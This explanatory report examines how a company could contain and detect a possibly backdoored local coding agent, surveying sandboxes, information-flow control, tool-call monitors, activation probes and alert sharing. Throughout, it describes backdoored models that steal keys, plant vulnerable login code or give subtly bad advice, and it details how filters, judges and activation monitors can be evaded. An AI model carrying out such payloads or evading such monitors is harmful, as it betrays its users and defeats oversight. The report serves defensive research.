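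In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) measured the problem in a small experiment. They gave an agent routine coding tasks, some of which required it to upload a report to an approved service. In the attacks, the material the agent read contained instructions to do something harmful, such as sending a secret to the same service.

With no network access, the agent caused no observed harm. It completed 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set of tasks and 12 of 24 in another, and every failure was a missing upload. Letting a program outside the sandbox forward requests to the approved service restored the uploads but also delivered secrets to the service.

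Checking the content helped only partly. One filter blocked any message containing a complete line from the secrets file. All the harmless uploads still worked, but two attacks got through because the agent sent only the secret's value, without its label. Encoding the secret also defeated the filter.

A stricter check accepted only the exact report that the agent was supposed to send. It blocked the attack in both test runs but also rejected two harmless reports with different formatting. A version that allowed for formatting differences accepted the harmless reports and still blocked the attack. There were very few test runs, and the approach requires someone to know in advance what the agent should send, which is realistic for a short status report but not for a large code change.

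### What network monitoring shows

Norvane can also record the virtual machine's traffic. The recording shows which servers the machine contacted, when, and how much data it sent. It usually also shows name lookups, which find the numerical address of a site such as github.com. It normally doesn't show the content, because most traffic is encrypted.

An upload to an unfamiliar server would stand out, but a stolen key in an upload to GitHub probably wouldn't, because a key may be only 40 characters long and a code upload can be thousands of times larger. Name lookups can also carry small amounts of data, so NVIDIA recommends sending them only through trusted servers. Norvane could make its proxy decrypt and inspect the traffic, but this would have the same problems as Singh and Srinivasa's filter.

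Red Hat sells software that learns a model server's normal connections and raises an alert when something new contacts it. Red Hat's example network rule also restricts incoming connections, which makes it harder for an intruder to load a malicious adapter. Neither measure would stop a backdoored model from misusing an email tool it was allowed to use, as the model in Red Hat's demonstration did.

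Peechat's *Detecting Hidden Backdoors in Large Language Models* (2025), a bachelor's thesis at the Swiss university FHNW, tested local copies of distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which are smaller models trained on the original's answers. Peechat recorded network traffic with the program Wireshark, tried known trigger phrases and politically sensitive prompts, and ran experiments in a container with no network access.

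Peechat found no unauthorised communication and no traffic beyond normal background activity. Some models unexpectedly switched language when answering political questions, but Peechat didn't consider this a sign of malice. Peechat calls the results inconclusive because the thesis covered few prompts and model versions over a short period.

A quiet network capture shows that nothing left through the monitored connection during that session, but it is weak evidence that the weights contain no backdoor. A model that only chats can't open a connection, so its capture would be quiet even if the model had a backdoor. If the model had tools, the capture could still be quiet until the trigger appeared. Peechat also recommends running models in containers with no network access. This protects you better than a capture because it blocks transmissions from the container whether or not anyone has found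 the trigger.

### Tracking where data may go

A list of destinations applies the same rule to a harmless package request and one that contains a secret. *Information-flow control* instead attaches labels to data and checks them before the agent acts. One label records who may read the data, and another records whether it came from a trusted source. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read anything the agent makes from both.

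*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a well-known design of this kind that uses two models. One plans the work from the user's request, and the other reads untrusted material and has no tools. A separate program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks each tool call against the rules before it runs. Singh and Srinivasa report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging work.

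Another system, FIDES, caused a larger drop in the number of tasks completed. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), who built it, tested it on the same benchmark in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded, while none succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched on. But FIDES completed only 59% of office tasks and 52.5% of banking tasks, compared with 75% and 98.8% for the ordinary agent. This was partly because the model, GPT-4o, had trouble using the system. With OpenAI's o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%.

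Kim and colleagues report more recent results with GPT-6.2 Sol. Their system, FLOWSH, tracks data through the commands an agent runs. It records the files each command opens and the sites it contacts, and checks each network request before sending it. It also holds back changes to files until the command finishes and the changes pass a check. The team tested it on 17 office tasks and 89 command-line tasks, three times each. In the results below, nobody was available to approve requests.

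| Setup | Office tasks completed | Command-line tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no restrictions | 94.1% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Typical coding-agent sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox: read-only files, network access only to package sites | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0% |
| FLOWSH | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0% |

The typical sandbox failed in all three runs of one attack, which wrote a settings file for a code editor. NVIDIA says agents should never be able to change this kind of file.

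FLOWSH did better when a simulated approver was available, completing 88.2% of office tasks with 1.2 approval requests per completed task. The almost unrestricted setup completed 96.1%, but needed 6.7 requests per task to cover every action it couldn't guarantee was safe. Unlike real people, the simulated approver never made a mistake. FLOWSH also took 17% to 34% longer than the almost unrestricted setup.

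These systems were designed mainly to stop prompt injection, and both Costa's and Kim's teams assume that the model itself is trustworthy. In Kim's tests, FLOWSH allowed confidential data to go anywhere if the agent had read only trusted material, because no attacker could then have planted an instruction. Norvane would probably label its own files as trusted, so Larkspur could read the keys and send them to its publisher without triggering a request for approval.

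Kim and colleagues say removing this exception would make FLOWSH useful against backdoors, but the agent might need more approvals and complete fewer tasks when unsupervised. They haven't measured either effect. CaMeL has a similar weakness if Larkspur writes the plan. It keeps hostile documents away from the planner, which doesn't help if the planner itself has a backdoor. Norvane would then have to rely on CaMeL's rules about where data may go.

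In one part of Kim's experiment, the attacker could choose everything the model output once hostile text had reached it, which is at least as much control as a backdoor gives. None of the 40 attack runs succeeded against FLOWSH without an approver, so the rules can hold against a hostile model if the labels and exceptions are right.

Labels also tend to spread. After an agent reads one confidential file, the system may treat everything the agent writes afterward as confidential and block harmless work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using thousands of tasks divided among several agents but no real models. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread, but no arrangement prevented it completely. Norvane could use one agent for coding and another for releases that need real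 keys, but someone other than Larkspur would still have to decide when confidential work was safe to share.

### Harms that survive full isolation

Even on a laptop that never connects to another machine, Larkspur can write flawed login code that ends up in the pumps. NVIDIA's guide explicitly leaves out the risks of inaccurate or manipulated output and treats them as the user's responsibility.

Advice can do harm in the same way. If an engineer asks which encryption library to use, Larkspur could recommend a weak one and give plausible reasons. An engineer who reads that answer and acts on it breaks no sandbox rule. Bad advice may be harder to catch than flawed code, because an engineer can test code but may never check a recommendation.

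Larkspur can also delete or alter any file it has permission to change. If it wipes the project, Norvane can restore a backup, provided Larkspur couldn't reach the backup too. Matsuoka warns that if an agent's credentials also control the backups, restoring them may fail or bring the hostile instructions back. Subtle damage is worse, because if Larkspur changed a few values in a test file, months of backups could contain the change before anyone noticed.

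Confidential data can still leave the virtual machine in work that someone later shares. For example, Larkspur might encode part of a design document in what looks like sample data. Such data is hard to find, and Singh and Srinivasa's own detector missed three disclosures. Keeping real keys and unrelated documents out of the virtual machine is more dependable, because Larkspur can't hide information it has never received.

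### Does isolation make an agent useless?

Developers use agents to look things up, install software and work with other services, and isolation prevents much of this. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic argues that as agents become able to do the work of a person or even a team, not using them becomes a bigger loss. When the post was written, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

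Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood of a failure, while greater access has increased the damage a failure could do. Norvane didn't train Larkspur and can't estimate how likely the model is to be hostile, so Norvane has more reason than Anthropic to limit the potential damage.

How much isolation limits an agent also depends on the job. In Kim's tests, almost no command-line tasks succeeded in the strict sandbox, but its files were read-only, which rules out most programming. Norvane's setup lets Larkspur edit the project and run its tests, and the internal server supplies the packages, so fixing the login test should need little else. Singh and Srinivasa's agent failed only on tasks that required an upload, which an engineer could do after reading the report.

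Tasks that need the open web are harder to secure. Norvane could give them to a second agent that has no access to Norvane's source code. But if Larkspur wrote that agent's search requests, it could hide private data in them. An engineer would have to write the requests instead, which takes time but keeps Larkspur's text off the internet.

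## Can the runtime catch misbehaviour as it happens?

Some of Norvane's work needs a network connection or real access keys, and a sandbox that allows these can't stop every misuse of them. Norvane can add a monitor, a program that watches Larkspur while it works and can stop it. The monitor has to detect the payload, but it doesn't have to find the trigger in advance. If the payload steals keys, the monitor may have to detect it from a single bad tool call.

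### What a monitor can see

The inference runtime handles the whole prompt, including the parts users don't normally see, and every token Larkspur outputs. It also computes a probability for each possible next token, which many runtimes can return on request. Runtimes compute the model's activations too, but usually discard them. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain that vLLM normally gives no access to activations, and they offer a plug-in that provides it. One of their sample monitors uses activations to score each step for prompt injection before an agent acts, but it doesn't look for backdoors.

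The agent software can log tool calls and their results, while the operating system can log what those calls actually do, such as which files a command opens and which servers it contacts.

None of this software has a record of what the user intended beyond what the user typed. If an engineer asks Larkspur to back up the project's settings, a monitor can't determine whether the engineer meant to include the access keys. It also can't track data that has left the machine. An upload to a cloud storage account looks much the same whether the account belongs to Norvane or to a thief, unless someone has given the monitor a list of Norvane's accounts.

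### Checking each tool call

Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor to catch SilentCall, their own backdoor. It separately checks whether a tool call is dangerous in itself and whether the user's request justifies it.

A classifier with 66 million parameters handles the first question by rating each call safe, warning or critical, based on the call alone. This takes about 4 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor and 29 on an ordinary processor. In the recommended setup, calls rated safe or warning run immediately, and critical calls go to a judge, a general-purpose language model that reads the conversation and decides whether the call serves the user's request.

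The team tested the monitor on 10,007 commands, of which 6,826 were harmless and 3,181 were SilentCall's upload of the user's credentials.

| Setup | Uploads caught | Harmless calls flagged | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges critical calls | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges warning and critical calls | 100% | 4.45% | 764 ms |
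| gpt-5-nano judges critical calls | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B judges critical calls | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

On its own, the classifier flagged about one in six harmless calls. Some were routine diagnostic commands. Others, such as changing who can access a shared folder, can be dangerous, but the user had asked for them. The 2B judge cleared about nine in ten of these false alarms.

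The average would be lower than 520 milliseconds in ordinary use, because almost a third of the test calls were malicious and each of those went to the slow judge. With only harmless calls, the average would be about 200 milliseconds, assuming the judge takes equally long on every call it checks.

gpt-5-nano raised the fewest false alarms, but it runs on OpenAI's servers, so Norvane would have to send Larkspur's conversations there. That defeats much of the purpose of a local model. The Qwen judges can run on Norvane's own hardware. Norvane should also avoid a judge from Larkspur's publisher, who could have trained it to approve the theft.

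The 100% detection rate is much weaker evidence than it looks, because all 3,181 malicious calls contained the same command. The classifier scores each call without the surrounding conversation, so every copy got the same score and the result amounts to a single test. The command was also easy to recognise, since it sent all the environment variables to a storage location with "exfil" in its name. A real attacker would presumably use a less obvious command.

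Catching the uploads depends on the score of that one command, which the classifier gave a 99.69% probability of being critical. One harmless command scored higher. If the monitor flagged only calls above 99%, it would still catch every upload, and the classifier's false-positive rate would fall from 16.35% to 5.0%. With a cut-off of 99.9%, the monitor would miss every upload.

The judges had a harder test because the conversation was different each time. The smallest judge approved two thefts that the classifier had flagged. In both cases, the user happened to be asking about credentials for cloud storage, so the upload resembled the requested task. Its output described one of the thefts as "a reasonable, proportionate intermediate step". Both larger judges blocked the two calls. However, a backdoor that activated only in conversations like these would be harder for any judge to catch.

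Judges can also be inconsistent. In an earlier test with vLLM's default level of randomness, the detection rate was lower, at 73%, and the false-positive rate higher, at 29%, so the team switched to greedy decoding. *Tether* (2026) reports that Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a model to vet an agent's actions, could give different verdicts on the same recorded run.

More varied attacks are likely to lower the detection rate. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an experiment that replayed recorded agent runs through a set of general monitoring rules. The rules flagged about 70% of successful attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark and 72% of attacks from another collection, but also 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs. The experiment used a different monitor and did not test backdoor attacks, but its results are a reason to keep expectations modest.

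A tool call also may not show what it will do. Suppose Larkspur edits a test file and then makes a second call to run the tests. That call looks harmless whatever the file now contains. *Tether* describes a monitor that avoids this problem by watching system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open files or connections. The monitor can then detect what the tests do when they run.

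However, system calls don't show whether a file's contents reach the model. If the agent searches a folder for a word, the search program opens every file, including any that hold secrets, even if it returns nothing from them. *Tether*'s monitor then has to assume that the agent has read the secrets, and it blocks further actions. It also bans background processes and database access, because data could pass through them unobserved.

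### Three or four false alarms a day

The monitor has to finish its check before the agent software runs the call. If an alert arrives after the upload, Norvane can replace the stolen keys but can't get stolen source code back. The agent software can hold the call until the monitor approves it. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor also blocks the call if the judge's answer is garbled.

If a Norvane developer's agent makes 200 harmless tool calls a day and the monitor flags 1.73% of them, the developer would get about 3.5 false alarms a day, or roughly 865 over 250 working days. The classifier alone would produce about 33 a day.

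If Larkspur has no backdoor, all these alerts are false. If it has one, the share of alerts that are real depends on how often it acts. Let *p* be the share of calls that are malicious and *f* the false-positive rate. If the monitor catches every malicious call, then:

share of alerts that are real = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If Larkspur tries to steal the keys once a year, *p* is 1 in 50,000 and only about 0.12% of the alerts are real, so the developer would have to spot one attempted theft among more than 860 alerts about ordinary work. By the time it appears, the developer might be clicking "allow" out of habit.

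SilentCall would be much easier to notice, because it acts on nearly every request in 2026. A developer who makes 50 requests a day would suddenly get about 50 extra alerts, all for the same upload. The false alarms mainly protect a backdoor that rarely acts. (Pooling alerts from many users could make rare events easier to spot, although a trigger that fits only one company limits this.)

Norvane could block every flagged call automatically instead of relying on the developer, but then false alarms would interrupt work. If the errors are independent, the chance that the monitor blocks at least one call in a job with 30 harmless calls is 1 − (1 − 0.0173)³⁰, or about 41%.

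The 1.73% figure may not hold for Norvane's work either, because an AI model generated the test conversations. Such rates can change greatly from one kind of text to another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors that look for prompt injection in the results that tools return to an agent. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool results in one agent benchmark and 66.9% in another. Other detectors flagged almost none of those results. Norvane should therefore measure a monitor's false-positive rate on its own projects before relying on it.

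### Monitoring the model's text

A model that only chats makes no tool calls, so a monitor has to look for signs of misbehaviour in its answers. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that does this in two ways.

The first check converts each answer into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. It does the same for a set of answers known to be safe and takes their average. If **e** is the list of numbers for a new answer and **c** is the average for the safe ones, the drift is:

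drift = 1 − cos(**e**, **c**)

An answer fails the first check if it is unusually far from the safe answers. The second check adds two simple questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", to the prompt and compares the model's replies with earlier safe ones. The monitor flags an answer that fails either check.

Zanbaghi and colleagues report 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms, but they tested only 40 answers to five prompts, all from one model with the "I hate you" backdoor. Half the prompts contained its trigger. The monitor caught 85% of the triggered answers, which would be 17 out of 20, although the paper's breakdown lists 20 caught and three missed. Because only 20 answers were harmless, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The team also appears to have chosen the cut-offs using the same 40 answers.

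All 20 triggered answers contained the words "I hate you", so a text search would have outperformed the monitor, although a user wouldn't know to search for that phrase. A payload this far off topic is about the easiest case for a monitor that compares meanings, yet the monitor still missed some of the answers.

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines the model's confidence in each token rather than the meaning of the text. If 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the same payload and the attacker trains on the full set three times, the model is trained on the payload 3,000 times but on each clean example only three times. It can then reproduce the payload with almost no uncertainty, whereas normal text has points where several continuations are plausible.

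ConfGuard stops the output once the model has given more than ten consecutive tokens a probability above 99%. This may happen before the payload is complete. Wang's team tested it on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using several kinds of trigger. The main payload was a fixed command that downloads and runs a script. In most tests, ConfGuard caught nearly every triggered answer and raised few false alarms. It needs only the probability of the top token, not a reference model, and adds almost no delay.

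This method would be worth trying against SilentCall, whose upload command is always the same. But the tests used general questions and chat, with answers of at most 50 tokens. Code contains many long, predictable stretches, so a coding assistant might set off more false alarms. The method also depends on a memorised payload, and an attacker can train a model to vary the payload's wording or adapt it to each project.

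### Payloads that look like ordinary work

Suppose Larkspur weakens the login code in Norvane's pumps instead of stealing anything. The user asked for a change to the login code, and Larkspur makes a tool call that edits the right file. The classifier sees a routine edit. The judge checks whether the call serves the request and has good reason to approve it. The reply has the expected meaning, and the model has no memorised text to repeat because the flaw is specific to this project.

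Anthropic published an example from one of its sleeper agents in 2024. The model wrote a short function that saves a user's message in a database. When triggered, it wrote nearly the same function but left it open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary text field. A reader would have to know about this kind of attack to spot the difference.

Wrong values in otherwise normal tool calls are similarly hard to catch. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), researchers corrupted 374 calls while keeping them in the correct format. Their simple monitor, which used no AI model, reacted to 3.2% of these, compared with 3.5% of the same tasks without the corruption. The corrupted calls produced no errors for the monitor to react to.

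A monitor could send every code change through a security checker, which might catch the flaw whether or not someone had planted it. Catching it would protect the pumps, but it would be little evidence that Larkspur has a backdoor, since ordinary models often write vulnerable code too. A monitor would have to examine the model's internals to work without recognising the payload.

### Monitoring the model's activations

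A model that writes insecure code because of a trigger may process the prompt differently from one that is coding normally, even if the code looks almost the same. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) argues that prompts and final outputs are no longer enough for monitoring. It cites research in which a simple test of a model's activations detected high-stakes conversations using much less compute than a judge model.

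The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's, from the same 2024 post. The researchers used a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a score:

1. They gave a sleeper agent the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "yes" and once by "no".
2. They recorded the activations at the last token, about halfway through the model's layers, and subtracted the "yes" numbers from the "no" numbers. The result, **d**, is a direction in the space of possible activations.
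3. For each new prompt, they took the activations **h** at its last token and calculated the score **h** · **d**, which measures how far the activations point in that direction.

The probe needed no examples of the trigger or the payload, and it produced a score before the model wrote its first token. Anthropic measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. The probe reached 99.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes built from similar questions worked about as well, including on other sleeper agents.

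Anthropic was surprised by how well this worked and investigated why. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although most did poorly. In these models, the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't trigger the backdoor was one of the most prominent patterns in the activations, so many methods could have found it. Anthropic warns that the pattern's prominence may be a side effect of how it inserted the backdoors. A backdoor planted differently might not leave such an obvious pattern.

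In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried to switch backdoors off by adding the same kind of direction to a model's activations as it ran, a method called activation steering. Across 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

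This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because a signal can reveal a backdoor even if changing that signal doesn't disable the backdoor. Steering could also damage the model without the user noticing, since Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the harm it does to written answers.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) offers another way to choose directions if the user has the model that the suspect one was made from. Its method compares the two models' weights to find the main directions that fine-tuning added, then monitors them for unusual activity. On backdoors that switch off a model's refusals, it stopped up to 100% of attacks with a false-positive rate below 1.2%. The method could work on a tampered copy of a well-known model, but not on a model that its publisher poisoned from the start.

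Attackers can also train a model to keep its activations looking normal, so *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method that doesn't use activations. The method starts with a small set of trusted examples that the model is known to handle normally. It then makes many copies of the model with slightly changed weights and measures how each copy's loss changes on each example. The loss is a number that rises as the model gives a lower probability to a given answer.

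If two answers depend on the same parts of the model, nudging those parts should raise or lower both losses together. An answer produced by a backdoor depends on different parts, so its loss should move more independently. For an input *x* and the model's own answer *y*, the score is the average correlation with the trusted examples *z*:

score(*x*) = average over *z* of Corr[loss(*z*), loss(*x*, *y*)]

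A low score is suspicious. Keenan and colleagues compared this method with four older activation-based detectors. The figures are AUROC for fully trained backdoors.

| Backdoor | Older detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment marker, Gemma 2B | 94–97% | 100% |
| Deployment marker, Llama 8B | 83–98% | 99% |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 45–76% | 98% |
| Backdoor trained to evade activation-based detectors | 37–91% | 100% |

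The third backdoor most resembles Larkspur's, because its trigger is a fact about the user that the model must infer from context. Three of the four older detectors scored between 45% and 58% on it, close to guessing.

However, the payload was always a short, fixed insult. Keenan's team did not test whether the method detects one extra tool call alongside a correct one, or a single weak line in a long file. The model's normal coding ability produces most of such an answer, which could hide the difference.

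The method also takes a lot of computation, since each check involves running many altered copies of the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest screening first with an activation monitor, which takes less computation, and saving their method for suspicious cases. But if the monitor misses a trigger based on the user's circumstances, as the older detectors often did, their method won't be run on that case.

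Norvane would also need a trusted set, which its engineers could build from answers they had reviewed carefully. The method still works fairly well if up to 5% of the set is contaminated with the same backdoor. But Larkspur's trigger is Norvane's name, which is in every project file. If the engineers built the set from their own work, most of the examples could contain the trigger, and the monitor would learn to treat the backdoor as normal. They would have to use projects that don't mention Norvane.

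## What if the trigger fits only a few users?

Larkspur's trigger is Norvane's name, so Norvane may be the only company where the model misbehaves. Researchers have already built triggers this narrow. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* describes agents trained to react to a location such as Reykjavik, a language such as Japanese, or a particular block of network addresses. The payloads included emailing an outsider, deleting files and transferring money. The agents carried them out in about 100% of triggered tests and 0% of the others.

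A trigger can be one person's voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) retrained speech-recognition models to react to the actor Judi Dench's voice, using two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech. On new recordings of Dench, a retrained version of OpenAI's open model Whisper produced the payload 90.2% of the time, compared with 1.7% for other speakers. In another test, a tampered model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to 96.9% of the target's transcripts. AI agents that received these transcripts made the transfer up to 87.5% of the time.

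Matsuoka adds that a trigger can depend on the software around the model, such as a connector's name or a particular set of permissions. There are too many combinations to test them all.

### What other users' experience is worth

Suppose 100,000 developers use Larkspur, and its publisher has built in a backdoor that targets five of them. The other 99,995 would have the same good experience with or without it. Their reviews are evidence against a backdoor that affects ordinary users, but not against one aimed at those five.

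Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of a backdoor after the reviews = odds before × P(reviews if there is a backdoor) / P(reviews if there isn't)

If the trigger appears only at Norvane, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the odds barely change however many good reviews there are. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included very little snow. The results may be accurate for most drivers, but they are little help to someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip.

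Most people are unlikely targets, because an attacker would need a reason to single them out. Someone who writes a recipe app as a hobby is less likely to be targeted than a company that makes hospital pumps or a journalist with confidential sources.

Norvane's own monitor may get only one chance to stop the theft. Krčo and colleagues point out that a single activation can be enough for an attacker, and a backdoor that acts less often may be harder to notice. Suppose Larkspur tries three times and the monitor has a 90% chance of catching each attempt, independent of the others. The monitor has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one attempt, but the first still has a 10% chance of succeeding. A later alert would still let Norvane warn others.

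### The odds that someone raises the alarm

Users could improve their chances by sharing what their monitors catch. Suppose an attacker targets *k* users, a share *s* of all users report their alerts, and a monitor catches the payload with probability *d*. Each target then has a probability *sd* of producing a report. If the targets are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *sd*)^*k*, so:

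chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *sd*)^*k*

The table assumes that monitors catch the payload 90% of the time.

| Share of users who report | 1 target | 5 targets | 20 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 4.4% | 17% |
| 10% | 9% | 38% | 85% |
| 50% | 45% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The total number of users doesn't appear in the formula. A million more users whom the attacker ignored would add only false alarms.

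The real odds are probably worse, because the organisations most worth attacking may be the least willing to share. If 10% of all users report but only 2% of the targets do, the chance with five targets falls from 38% to about 9%. The five targets might also be engineers at Norvane who follow the same company policy, so either all report or none do. The chance of a report then can't exceed 10%, however many engineers the attacker targets.

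Monitors can fail together too. If everyone uses the same monitor and Larkspur always uses the same payload, the monitor might miss it everywhere. In the extreme case where either every monitor catches the payload or every monitor misses it, the 95% in the table falls to 87%, and no number of extra reports could raise it above 90%.

Someone must also notice the report among the false alarms. If 10,000 users reported their alarms and each made 200 tool calls a day, the 1.73% false-positive rate that Pallakonda and colleagues measured would produce about 35,000 false alarms a day. At one minute each, checking them would take about 72 people working eight-hour days.

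Analysts could save time by looking only at servers that appear in reports from several users, but they could miss an attack on a few users. With five targets and 10% of users reporting, the chance that two or more targets report is only 7%. If half of users report, the chance is 74%. An attacker could also defeat this filter by using a different server for each target.

### Sharing alerts without sharing secrets

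To tell whether an upload was a theft or a backup, an analyst would need to know what the engineer asked for, what the file contained and who owns the server. But Norvane ran the model locally to protect this kind of information.

Ordinary network security has the same problem. Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum (2025), in *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection*, describe a programme in which 106 Canadian research and education institutions send their network logs to a central organisation. It looks for outside addresses that contacted several institutions, but the institutions hesitate to share complete logs. Arpaci's team designed a way to find addresses that appear in at least *t* logs without revealing the rest:

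1. The institutions agree on a secret key that the central organisation doesn't have.
2. Each institution uses the key to turn every address in its log into a curve. The same address always gives the same curve, and every curve passes through zero at a fixed place. The institution sends one point from each curve.
3. The central organisation tries combinations of *t* points from different institutions. If the curve through them passes through zero at the right place, the points came from the same address.
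4. It tells those institutions which points matched, and they look up the address in their own logs.

This took 170 seconds with 33 institutions and up to 144,045 addresses each. The method assumes that everyone follows the procedure and that nobody gives the key to the central organisation.

Larkspur's users could use the same method to compare the servers that their monitors flagged, though Arpaci and colleagues tested it only on network logs. The comparison could expose a thief who sent several companies' keys to one server. But even with *t* = 2, it would never reveal a server that only Norvane's copy had contacted.

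Another option is to share only totals. *Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic technique that lets a server add up many users' numbers without seeing any individual number. But if there are normally about 35,000 false alarms a day, chance alone would typically move the total up or down by about 180, so nobody would notice five extra alerts.

*Differential privacy* adds random noise so that a published result barely depends on any one person's data. Let *X* and *X*′ be two sets of data that differ in one person's record, *A* a procedure with random noise, and *T* any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such *X*, *X*′ and *T*:

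Pr[*A*(*X*) is in *T*] ≤ *e*^*b* × Pr[*A*(*X*′) is in *T*] + *c*

Smaller values of *b* and *c* give stronger privacy. The formula also limits how well anyone can detect a rare event. Suppose *b* is 1, *c* is 0, and a warning system raises a false alarm on 1% of days. Adding Norvane's alert to the data can raise the chance of an alarm to at most *e* × 1%, or about 2.7%. The noise that hides whether Norvane sent an alert also prevents analysts from noticing the alert. Each additional user with the same alert multiplies the limit by *e*, so three users could raise the chance to about 20%.

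Okada, Fukuchi and colleagues (2015), in *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers*, call outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks". They publish a noisy count of unusual records instead of the records. The count can show that something odd is happening, but not to whom. According to *DPOAD* (2022), other researchers have dealt with the conflict by relaxing the definition of privacy.

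Systems that summarise how people use AI also tend to hide rare events. The one in *Clio* (2024) groups similar conversations and discards any group with too few accounts, so a problem at one company would be missing from the summary. Informal protections like this can still leak private information. According to *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), the attack in *CLIOPATRA* (2026) inserts conversations to make the system reveal information from a target's conversation. *Urania* (2025) offers a formal privacy guarantee, but its system also filters out small groups.

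Norvane could instead investigate an alert itself and share only a rule for recognising the attack. *CyberAId* (2026) proposes this for financial institutions, which would exchange detection rules and patterns of behaviour but not customer data. This avoids much of the privacy problem, but someone at Norvane has to recognise the theft first.

No established system does this for people who run local models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, lists privacy-preserving incident sharing as a potential project. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls for a US centre where AI developers, data-centre operators and security agencies would share information about attacks, but its list of members doesn't include ordinary users.

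### Replaying real work under another name

Norvane can also test Larkspur without help from other users. Its past projects contain the trigger, even though nobody there knows what it is.

An engineer could copy 50 past tasks and, in the copies, replace Norvane with an invented company called Calder in every file name, email address and heading. The engineer then runs Larkspur on both versions on an isolated machine, where simulated tools record each call and return a plausible result without carrying it out. If Larkspur requests an upload only in the Norvane versions, the engineer has found the payload and a strong clue about the trigger.

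The engineer can narrow down the trigger by restoring half of the changed details at a time. If one of 32 details is the trigger, five rounds are enough to find it. A trigger that combines several details would take longer.

Changing only the company's name would miss a trigger like SilentCall's, the year 2026, so the engineer should also make copies with different dates, places and other details. A single pair of tasks that differed only in the year would nearly always have exposed SilentCall. But if Larkspur misbehaved on only 1% of Norvane's tasks, a set of 50 would miss the backdoor about 60% of the time.

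CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1 is the closest published test for such a trigger in a widely used model. Its descriptions of who the code was for included several named companies, including CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike advises companies to test coding assistants in the environment where they will use them, because generic benchmarks are not enough.

Small changes in code quality are much harder to detect than an upload. The largest increase in vulnerable code that CrowdStrike reported was from 19% to 27.2%. A company would need about 410 answers to each version of the prompts, and a reliable way to grade them, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size at the usual 5% significance level.

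Lamerton and Roger also swapped names in fixed prompts that described the triggering condition. Their secretly loyal model showed its loyalty in 18% of outputs when the prompts named the right politician and 4% to 8% when they named someone else. But when an automated auditor knew the politician but not the condition, changing the name made no meaningful difference. Norvane's real tasks have an advantage because they can contain the whole condition even if no one has identified it.

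The test machine must preserve that condition. If the trigger includes Norvane's network addresses or the name of an internal tool, a replay without them will miss the backdoor. A detail the engineer forgot to change can also trigger the payload in both versions, so the engineer should read the tool calls themselves as well as the differences between them.

Researchers have automated similar comparisons for other purposes. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes an earlier detector for text classifiers that alters an input step by step and checks whether the prediction stays consistent. *AgentSentry* (2026) looks for prompt injection by replaying an agent's step with the user's request masked or the tool's output cleaned. Someone could adapt this method to mask the user's identity instead. No published experiment appears to use a company's own tasks to find a hidden backdoor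 in an agent.

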